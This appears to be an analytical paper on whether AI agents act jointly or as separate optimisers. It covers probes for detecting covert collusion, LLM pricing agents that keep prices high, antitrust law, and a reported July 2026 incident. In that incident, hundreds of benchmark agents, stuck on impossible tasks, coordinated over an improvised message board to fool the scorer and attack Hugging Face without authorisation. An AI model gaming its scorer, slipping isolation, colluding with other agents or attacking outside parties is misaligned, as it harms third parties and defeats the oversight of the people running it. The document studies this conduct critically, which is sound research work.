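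A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A second type of detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Mohsin and Rahman then trained a better probe, with refusers among its negative examples. It separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the brief and the private messages from the agents' context. In an early version of the benchmark, a probe flagged every lone "colluder", which had no partner to collude with.

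To isolate the decision, they gave agents identical prompts that let each one choose whether to join. They trained a probe on the clearest cases, 674 agents that joined and 560 that refused, and it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on new scenarios. It separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the brief was gone, so the activations seem to carry some information about the decision. The probe was still weak as an alarm, because even its best version caught only 45% of attempts with false alarms in 1% of honest episodes.

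The probe's worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private. Mohsin and Rahman conclude that the probe responds more to private agreement than to covert intent. That is a fault in a collusion monitor, but a test for joint action should detect honest partners too.

The researchers also tested whether the models use the activation pattern that the better probe detects. When they erased this pattern from colluders' activations, collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%, while erasing a random pattern had no such effect. But adding the pattern to refusers didn't make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman think the pattern may represent an active goal that the agent hasn't rejected, though they haven't tested this directly.

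None of these probes does well on collusion that arises without instructions. Rose and colleagues found only partial transfer to such cases. On another set of episodes, where agents colluded openly, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a simple classifier that counted words reached 0.89. Probing a model's internal states therefore isn't always a better way to detect collusion than reading what it writes.

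A probe for joint action would need similar controls. The training data would have to include agents acting as partners and agents playing best responses, with the same instructions, payoffs and choices in both groups. It should also include agents that agreed to a plan only because it raised their own payoff. The researcher would first have to find out which agents were partners, for instance by stalling a job in their last encounter and seeing which ones restart it even though this lowers their own payoff. If the labels came from the agents' own cooperative language, the probe would learn to detect that language rather than joint action.

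## Applying the tests to pricing agents

Competition law treats joint action and equilibrium outcomes differently. Two sellers that agree to charge high prices break the law in both the United States and the European Union, and they risk large penalties. It is usually legal for them to reach the same prices by each watching the other and choosing its most profitable response, although customers pay just as much. Many firms now let software set their prices, so courts may have to decide whether high prices came from joint action or equilibrium when nobody at either firm knows how the software arrived at them.

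### What the law asks for

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute on cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts read all three words as requiring some form of agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel-pricing software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit lists the phrases courts use for such an agreement, including "meeting of minds" and "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The second phrase closely resembles Gilbert's account of joint action, which is based on joint commitment.

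Parallel pricing alone doesn't prove an agreement, because sellers can produce it independently. If a town has two petrol stations, each knows that the other would match a price cut within the hour, so neither cuts. Economists call this tacit collusion. A court that condemned it would have to order each station to set prices as if the other weren't there. American courts therefore ask for "plus factors", of which the Third Circuit names three types:

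- The firm had a motive to fix prices.
- It acted against its own interests, in a way that would be irrational in a competitive market.
- There are signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

The court accepts that in a market with few sellers, the first two types of evidence may show only that each firm's best price depends on the others' prices. The third type therefore usually matters most.

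European law goes a little further, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without reaching an agreement. Firms may still adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. *Eturas* (2016) concerned travel agencies whose shared booking system had sent them a notice capping discounts. The Court held that agencies that knew about the notice could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting publicly.

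### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that pricing programs can learn on their own to charge more than the competitive price. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each price earns in each situation. They punished price cuts with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods. But the programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could exploit them, so it was unclear whether a firm would ever use them.

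Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and could leave itself written plans. The agents could communicate only through prices, and they weren't told how demand worked or that the competitor was a program.

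Both versions of the prompt, P1 and P2, told the agent to maximise long-run profit. P1 added that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability", while P2 added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs with each prompt, both produced prices above the single-period Nash equilibrium. Prices were higher under P1 than under P2, and sometimes exceeded what a monopolist owning both firms would charge. Profits under P1 were close to the monopolist's.

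The table gives averages from the last 50 periods for the runs where the paper reports them. P3 is a version of P2 that says earlier profit is always better than later profit.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium of one period | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, P3 | 1.69 | 28.25 |
| GPT-4, P2 | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, P1 | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopolist owning both firms | 1.92 | 33.75 |

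Other experiments show how much the result depends on the instructions and on which agents are paired. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient, identical agents kept prices high, and differences between agents generally weakened this effect. But when agents differed only in model size, the effect could be stronger, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. When the prompt told agents to avoid collusion, prices fell to about 1.03 to 1.05, near cost and below the Nash price.

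In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini agents choose quantities instead of prices. In their two-player example, an agent that produces x when total output is X earns 15x − xX. At the Nash equilibrium, each agent produces 5 units and earns 25, but each would earn 28.1 if both produced 3.75. Agents told to consider only the current round reached the equilibrium. In a repeated game, one agent cut its output to 4 in round 2, the other followed, and both were at 3.75 by round 5. When the researchers forced one agent to produce 5.625, the other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut back.

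In the last round, an agent switched to its exact best response, so it had apparently cooperated for the sake of later rounds, even though the earlier behavior looks like a partnership that recovers from a dispute. The prompts also explain much of the cooperation. The prompt that Yao and colleagues print for a related game instructs the agent to signal its willingness to cooperate, match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits it. A firm that gave its pricing agent those instructions would have put its own intention to coordinate in writing. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with persistent memory divided several product markets between them without direct communication.

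### Would a price cut have paid?

Fish and colleagues argue that their agents kept prices high partly because they feared a price war. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned one, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. The researchers then reset runs to an early period and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised its next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that can't explain the opposite effects. So the written concern affects the price, though 0.039 is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the Nash and monopoly prices.

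Their market is simple enough to check whether the fear was justified. A seller charging p against a rival charging r sells

q = 100 × e^(4(2 − p)) / (e^(4(2 − p)) + e^(4(2 − r)) + 1)

units, each of which costs 1 to make. If both charge 1.92, each earns 33.7. A seller that cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92 earns 41.0, the most it can get. If the rival would then charge the Nash price forever, cutting isn't worthwhile for a seller that gives the next period a weight of at least 0.39. A high price can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

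The agents' measured reactions were much milder than that. Under P1, when one agent's price was 1 lower, the other's was about 0.10 lower in the next period, and roughly half of any change carried over to the next period. At those rates, a seller that cut its price by 0.26 for one period would gain 7.2 in profit at once and lose about 2.6 later. These are averages from ordinary price movements, and a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. But they suggest the agents may have been avoiding a price war that wouldn't have happened.

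Two other results support the same conclusion. When a P1 agent met a P2 agent, the P2 agent charged less and earned more. Prices above the monopoly level also leave both sellers worse off than a small joint reduction would. P3 was meant to test the retaliation explanation. Threats should work less well on a seller that cares less about the future, yet prices hardly changed. The test is inconclusive, because an agent can prefer earlier profit and still have a weight well above 0.39, and because P3 agents wrote about price wars more often than P2 agents.

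### Equilibrium, joint action or neither

A high price sustained by fear of retaliation is an equilibrium if the fear is accurate. It is also joint action if the sellers arranged the price together and the threat only keeps them to that arrangement. The GPT-4 agents' high prices may have been neither, because undercutting might well have been more profitable.

By most criteria, the pricing is not joint action, or it is unclear whether it is. Gilbert requires the agents to express readiness to be committed to each other, and they never did. A plan to avoid price wars "to protect profit margins" is individual reasoning. On Bratman's account, each agent would have to intend that *both* keep their prices high, partly through the other's intention. Each benefits from the other's high price, but nothing in the experiment shows that either would help the other maintain it. Butterfill and Sinigaglia's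 account is the exception because it would probably count the pricing as joint action, as it does hawk-dove, with high profits for both firms as the collective goal.

Two changes to the experiment would separate the explanations better. One is to let an agent offer a final-period discount that its competitor will never find out about. The other is to replace the competitor with a script that always charges 1.92, and to tell the agent that the script never reacts.

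| Why the agent charges 1.92 | Secret final discount | Script that never reacts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of retaliation | Cuts to about 1.66 | Cuts to about 1.66 |
| Commitment to a partner | Stays at 1.92 | Cuts, since it has no partner |
| Habit or poor optimisation | Stays high | Stays high |

These predictions don't match the legal test. Members of human cartels often cheat when they think nobody will notice, and the Third Circuit repeats the old rule that prices "are fixed when they are agreed upon", whether or not the parties keep to them. An agent that took the secret discount could still have made an illegal agreement. A record of how the arrangement began matters more to a court than proof that the agents kept to it.

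Such a record may exist when agents can exchange messages. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which language models used other channels to collude. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) argued that price signals alone probably wouldn't be enough for collusion when firms differ and disagree about the terms. Fish and colleagues' results count against that argument, at least in a simple market, because prices stayed above the Nash level even when one firm's product was better than the other's.

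### High prices without threats

Sellers don't need threats to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a seller that uses a no-regret learning algorithm, which in the long run does about as well as the best single price would have done. A second seller then chooses its pricing policy. The paper proves that prices end up above the competitive level as long as the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. This holds even if the second seller's policy never reacts to the first seller and so can't contain a threat.

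As a simplified example, suppose seller 2 in the market above charges 1.65 in every period, whatever seller 1 does. Seller 1 experiments and learns that its best price is 1.55. Seller 1 then earns 30.0 and seller 2 earns 23.7, whereas each would earn 22.3 at the Nash prices. Seller 2 could briefly earn more by cutting its price to about 1.51, but seller 1 would learn to cut its price too.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that such behaviour can be an equilibrium when sellers choose algorithms instead of prices. With one pair of algorithms, prices are close to the monopoly level and neither seller gains by switching to another algorithm. Because neither algorithm contains explicit threats, a regulator that searched only for punishments would miss this behaviour.

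### Auditing a seller's regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose that a regulator use a seller's own data to estimate the seller's regret, rather than look for threats or agreements. Regret is how much more the seller would have earned by pricing differently while everyone else's prices stayed the same. A seller that adjusts well to the market should have little regret in the long run.

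Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 in five periods and 1.47 in the next five. Seller 1 earns about 279.6 in total. There are two ways to calculate its regret:

- *Best-in-hindsight regret* compares this with the best single price for all ten periods. That price is about 1.59, which would have earned 306.9, so the regret is 27.3, or 2.7 per period.
- *Calibrated regret* allows a different replacement for each price the seller charged. Replacing 1.92 with 1.66 gains 7.2 in each of five periods, and replacing 1.47 gains nothing. The regret is about 36, or 3.6 per period.

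*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues for the calibrated version because, if a seller's algorithm satisfies only the weaker one, an opponent can manipulate the seller into charging high prices. In the example without threats, seller 1 has almost no regret of either kind, but seller 2 has a regret of about 1.9 per period and would fail the test.

A regulator won't have the demand formula, so it has to learn from the data what other prices would have earned. The original audit required an algorithm to charge every possible price with some probability. The refined audit drops this requirement and uses the highest calibrated regret consistent with the data, so missing data counts against the seller.

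The audit isn't designed to separate joint action from equilibrium. It fails both a seller that charges 1.92 under a cartel agreement and one that charges 1.92 for fear of a price war, because either could have gained by undercutting if nobody reacted. If every seller passes, their prices over time approach a correlated equilibrium of the single-period game, which in this market means prices near 1.47.

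Its main weakness is that it requires knowing the seller's costs. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* shows that an algorithm can pass by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. In the market above, a price of 1.92 is the best response to 1.92 for a seller whose unit cost is about 1.53. A seller with a true cost of 1 could pretend to have that higher cost and appear to have no regret. Auditors can check the price of a hotel's laundry contract, but the cost of wear on a room or of turning away a later guest is easy to dispute.

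### Shared pricing software in court

The American cases of 2025 and 2026 concern competitors that buy recommendations from the same software company, rather than agents that learn separately. Lawyers describe the alleged arrangement as a wheel, with the software company as the hub, its customers as the spokes, and an agreement among the customers as the rim. If the customers have no agreement with each other, there are only separate contracts between each of them and the software company.

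In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each bought a licence for the same pricing software (*Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*). The court said the hotels would undoubtedly break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow the software's recommendations. But on appeal the plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels made such an agreement, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision Settlement and New Legislation Part 2* explains. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

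The Third Circuit reached the opposite result for Atlantic City casino-hotels in July 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. The complaint alleges that the hotels continuously sent private price and occupancy data to the software and accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. It also alleges that their occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while room revenue rose by about 22%. The court had to take the allegations as true at this stage, so it hasn't found that anyone colluded.

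If the software's recommendations work like the common signal in a correlated equilibrium, widespread compliance doesn't show a rim (an agreement among the hotels). The plaintiffs say that complying wasn't in each hotel's interest, because an empty room also costs a casino-hotel gambling revenue, so at least some hotels should have cut their rates. The court agreed that this supports an inference of collusion and wrote that it could "think of no other explanation". That seems too strong, since fear of retaliation is another explanation, and the same opinion describes how that fear works in markets with few sellers.

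The pooled data are better evidence. A hotel that fears a price war has a reason to keep its rates up, but no obvious reason to let its rivals benefit from its private data unless it expects to benefit from theirs. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* also identifies data pooling as a significant variable in these cases. The complaint also alleges that each hotel knew the others were supplying data and knew that the others knew this too. Gold and Sugden's objection applies to this allegation, because agents who optimise separately can also have common knowledge.

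The Department of Justice would accept less. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) describes the federal agencies as arguing that an invitation to act collectively, followed by conduct that accepts it, can be enough, and that signing up with a common software provider can count as acceptance. This is close to Gilbert's expression of readiness, except that customers express readiness to the provider rather than to each other.

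The largest group of cases involves RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* reports that RealPage's settlement with the Department of Justice bars it from marketing algorithms that use competitively sensitive data less than a year old or related to active leases. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Renters separately reached settlements of $359.9 million with the defendants, and *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported in November that a court had approved them. The payments don't establish joint action, because RealPage didn't admit liability and the notice from the renters' lawyers (Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld, 2026) states that the settling defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court hasn't decided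 who is right.

### Should the law look at outcomes instead?

The case for judging outcomes starts with the customer, who pays 1.92 whether or not the sellers agreed on that price. Requiring proof of agreement made more sense when sellers usually had to talk to coordinate, which left evidence. Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices without talking to each other, and the merchants using such agents could all be acting in good faith. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude, it answered no. Under a law based on the parties' intent, there may be no violation, however large the harm.

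The case for keeping the requirement is that a firm must be able to tell in advance what it may not do. A shopkeeper can follow the instruction "Don't agree on prices with competitors", but following "Don't let your prices stay above the competitive level" requires knowing demand and everyone's costs. The second rule would also punish a seller whose software is merely bad at finding the best price. The International Center for Law & Economics raised a related worry in the Atlantic City case when it asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas would be breaking the law. The court replied that the hotels allegedly did much more. On the other side, the American Antitrust Institute complains in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* that the Las Vegas ruling would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny altogether.

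The agreement requirement is easier to defend for punishment than for prevention. Heavy damages are hard to justify against a firm that neither intended a high price nor knew how its software reached one. But a regulator can restrict a pricing tool without blaming anyone. One simple option is to instruct pricing agents not to collude, although few firms would do this voluntarily because the instruction brought prices close to cost in the experiment.

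According to Mondaq's round-up, California kept the agreement requirement when it amended its antitrust law in 2025 to prohibit using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* reports that New Jersey has since enacted a law that regulates algorithmic rent-setting directly. The RealPage settlement also restricts the software directly, by limiting the data it can use. None of these measures would affect two language-model agents that each have access only to public prices and separately learn to keep their own prices high.

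## Applying the tests to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Fish and colleagues' pricing agents could communicate only through prices. The agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 communicated far more freely, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

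Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program using a specified flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be done that way. Agents with such tasks looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, so they wanted a trick that would fool it on any task.

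One agent's discovery could therefore raise every agent's score. That would give the agents good reason to swap information whether they were partners or separate optimisers, so we can't tell from the 70,000 messages which they were.

### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, and label each recruit's reason or reasons for joining.

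| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

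About 60% of the agents seemed to want mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records. Neither motive shows whether an agent was a partner or an optimiser, because an agent could have either motive for its own benefit or for everyone's. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting to share.

The researchers didn't have time to check these labels in detail. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model made errors, and Wijk and colleagues worry that it exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. The researchers had little time to read the results of their searches for large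 joint projects and team structures, which were the searches most relevant to joint action and the ones they examined least.

### Dividing the work

The agents divided the work. One agent did much of the organising, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to this organiser. During the attack, agents specialised in separate "lanes", and several other agents took over assigning those lanes.

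Most of the traffic was less organised than this suggests. The researchers sorted the messages by their wording, and about 37,000 shared information or ideas while 19,000 asked for something. Only about 3,800 belonged to the category for claiming tasks, proposing plans or telling others to wait. (Some assignments used other wording, so this is probably an undercount.)

Division of labour fits Grosz and Kraus's model of a shared plan only if each agent also intends the others to succeed in their parts. An agent might instead take an assignment because it had no better idea of its own, or because it treated a message from another agent as an instruction, a possibility Wijk and colleagues raise. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how often agents turned down assignments and whether they accepted ones that didn't help with their own tasks.

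### Help that could not be repaid

Agents that were stuck got help. In the first message on the main board, an agent asked for ideas about an impossible task. It later shared its notes with a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer became the main organiser. In another exchange, an agent asked another agent for a working solution. The second agent didn't have one, but offered to review the first agent's attempt.

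This help took little effort, and the helper could hope for something in return. The experiments on the scorer required a greater sacrifice. Some agents agreed to tests that would probably make them fail their own tasks, or that would produce results only after they had stopped running. Such an agent couldn't use what the test revealed, and nobody could return the favour. These cases are close to the final encounter that a well-designed test would use, and they are strong evidence against the idea that every agent cared only about its own score.

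However, even slight concern for others could explain these sacrifices. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its test will raise each of 300 other agents' chances by 1 percentage point. The test then adds 3 expected passes among the others. An agent that gives another's pass even 1% of the weight of its own will volunteer, because 3 × 0.01 is more than 0.02. If its own chance were 50%, it would need to give each other agent's pass about 17% of the weight of its own.

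Many volunteers thought their chances were poor because they had already seen their answer in a way they expected the scorer to punish. Recruiters also looked for agents with little budget left. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated before a test because "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance". Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that it was giving up very little because "our own utility maybe already near zero".

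The recruiters' behaviour also matters on Bratman's account, where one condition is that each agent intends the others to act through their own intentions. The recruiters persuaded and sometimes pressed their volunteers, but the published cases don't show them forcing anyone. A recruiter might still have seen a volunteer as a tool that happened to respond to arguments. It would help to know whether recruiters ever released a volunteer whose prospects had improved.

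### Adjusting plans to one another

The best example of agents fitting their plans together comes from a small team that kept a shared file only one member, B, was supposed to write. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. Another member, D, had a copy, but first considered whether breaking the single-writer rule was worse than leaving the file missing. D looked for a precedent, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when nobody did. When B came back, it thanked D and said it would hold off writing.

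D had its own reason to want the file back, so restoring it isn't evidence of partnership. The countdown is better evidence, because it delayed something D wanted in order to protect B's role. An optimiser might also have waited, to avoid a clash that would damage the file. But the episode includes much of what Bratman describes: roles, an unexpected problem, and changes on both sides that kept the work going.

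Other agents adjusted badly. One gave the board about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to hold, and suspected a peer that was "reckless or malign", in the researchers' paraphrase. These failures don't prove that the agents were acting separately, since partners in a joint action can also be careless, but they suggest that what held for B and D may not hold for 1,200 agents.

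### Promises and notice

One agent, KAM1196A, promised to run a test that would probably ruin its own chances, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent asked it to "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that "continuity and fairness says go". It seems to have decided to keep its word, but Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that it did.

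Much of this fits Gilbert's account. One agent had openly committed itself, a second objected when it wavered, and the first cited its commitment as a reason to continue when stopping looked better for itself. But the second agent also argued that the results would "save hundreds" and that KAM1196A had nothing left to lose, and the commitment may have added little to those arguments.

In another case, an agent wanted to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the board for consent first. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. The first agent could probably have sent the email without the others finding out, so its request suggests that it gave the board some authority over its actions.

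At least one agent came close to giving the notice that a joint persistent goal requires. It found that a shared login no longer worked and, although it no longer needed the board itself, told the others that this line of work was no longer viable. Several agents also passed on what they knew as their runs were ending.

We don't know how common this was. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Those agents had no chance to give notice, so we can't infer anything about their commitments from their silence. The main organiser is a more relevant case because it seemed to lose interest in the attack when its idea about Hugging Face didn't work out. The researchers don't report whether it told the agents it had assigned to that idea,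 and its transcript ends soon afterwards.

### Who "we" refers to

The word "we" appears often in the published reasoning, but in many places it refers to one agent. The agent that worried about "our chance" meant its own, and called the others the "team". Another wrote that the board "helps others but we don't need" the help. Counting uses of "we" would therefore greatly overstate the amount of team reasoning.

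The reasons the agents gave are more useful, and they vary:

- KAM1196A wrote "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice", which compares results for the whole group. A team reasoner might do this, but so might an altruist.
- The same agent had earlier written "We should obey collective", which sounds more like following orders.
- An agent that knew the attack was outside its task wrote "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It was going along with the crowd.

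Written reasoning doesn't always give the real reason for a choice, and much of the published reasoning from this attack isn't in the agents' own words. OpenAI let the researchers publish only thirty snippets verbatim, and the researchers paraphrased others. A fair test for team reasoning would need people to read the original text from a random sample of agents and check what each "we" referred to.

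On Butterfill and Sinigaglia's account, at least part of the activity was joint action. Many agents' actions were coordinated by assignments and requests to hold, in ways that would normally help the agents learn about the scorer. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an "automated agent collective" acting offensively without authorisation. But Jørgensen and colleagues' test for whether the board behaved as one agent needs a kind of one-agent model that neither report describes.

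### The agents that did not join

About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but most of them probably did not refuse to join. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 active agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined. At most about 50 of the agents that stayed out therefore came from this group. The other 450 or so may have stopped before the attack, arrived after it, or been on the board only briefly. The researchers give no breakdown.

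They do describe one agent that refused to take part because it concluded that another agent was doing something malicious. A second agent joined but decided not to interfere with machines Hugging Face was using, because of the ethical risks.

The high rate of joining is weak evidence of a joint decision. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed that an early step in the attack had worked. A committed team might respond that fast, but so might copies of one model that each read the same confirmation. Some of the agents counted as joining may also have taken part only briefly. It would help to know whether anyone criticised the agents that stayed out, or whether those agents acted as if they owed an explanation.

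### Could copies serving their own scores explain it?

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model. OpenAI found that 22% of the benchmark's tasks had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. So most of the agents were probably stuck on the same kind of task, and would tend to think of the same way around it.

Some of what looks like coordination probably comes from the agents' similarity. Agents understood messages too terse for an outsider to make much sense of, and Wijk and colleagues suggest they had the context because they were copies with similar tasks. Two agents also thought of a personal mailbox about five hours apart, apparently independently. Nobody used the first mailbox. The second caught on slowly, until another agent looked at an existing inbox and deliberately copied what it called a new convention. Similar habits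 can explain why two agents had the idea, but its later spread involved agents learning from each other.

Self-interest also explains much of the sharing, since posting a file took little effort and reading one could help. But a purely self-interested agent should let others take the risks and then read their results. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice such free-riding, although agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks. Explicit trades of help for help were also rare. Both observations count against self-interest, but less than they would in most settings, because an agent with an impossible task has no better use for its budget.

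Training could also explain the main model's behavior. OpenAI had trained the model for persistence and for collaboration with other agents, and thinks the model's habit of using improvised channels grew out of that training. A model that learned in training to accept tasks from other agents might keep accepting them without being disposed to help those agents succeed. It might equally have learned a disposition to help, which can still count toward joint action, even though it was trained, if it extends to new problems.

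General kindness is harder to defend as an explanation, because the same agents that gave up their own chances to help peers went on to attack a company that had done nothing to them. This is only a rough comparison between a partner and an outsider, since helping a peer and sparing a stranger require different sacrifices. Still, any concern the agents had seems to have been mostly for each other.

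### Analyses that would decide between them

We can learn more from the incident without repeating it, because the existing transcripts contain several accidental perturbation tests for which the three main explanations predict different results.

| What to examine | If agents served their own scores | If they followed habits or orders | If they acted as partners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteers that still had a good chance of passing | Almost none | As common as volunteers with no chance | Present when the test would help others enough |
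| Agents whose own tasks were solvable | They leave once they have what they need | They help when asked | They also offer help unasked |
| Assignments of no use to the recipient's task | Agents ignore them | Agents accept them, whatever their purpose | Agents accept those that serve the common goal, and say so if they drop them |
| Agents whose coordinators stopped on 12 July | They return to their own tasks | They wait, or repeat old assignments | They take over unfinished work or find new coordinators |

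The last row is probably the most informative, because the coordinators disappeared without warning while the board stayed open. Activity then fell sharply, partly because so many agents had stopped. By 13 July a new agent was coordinating others, so some organisation had recovered. An analyst could take each agent that lost its coordinator but kept running, and record what it did next.

Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these experiments never appeared on the board, so they can also serve as a baseline. Comparing their private attempts with those of agents on the board would show how much similarity comes from the model and the tasks alone. The roughly 500 agents that didn't join the attack need sorting into those that weren't running, hadn't heard of it, were busy or refused. In each analysis, people should read a random sample, because the most striking anecdotes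 are the most likely to look like teamwork.

Researchers would need new runs to find out whether an agent volunteered because of a promise, an order or the expected benefit to others. They could replay the agent's decision with one of these removed from the messages it had read. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it supplied only about 5% of the agents, and its choices may not match those of the main model, which was trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI would have to run the replays itself or give outside researchers controlled access to the main model.
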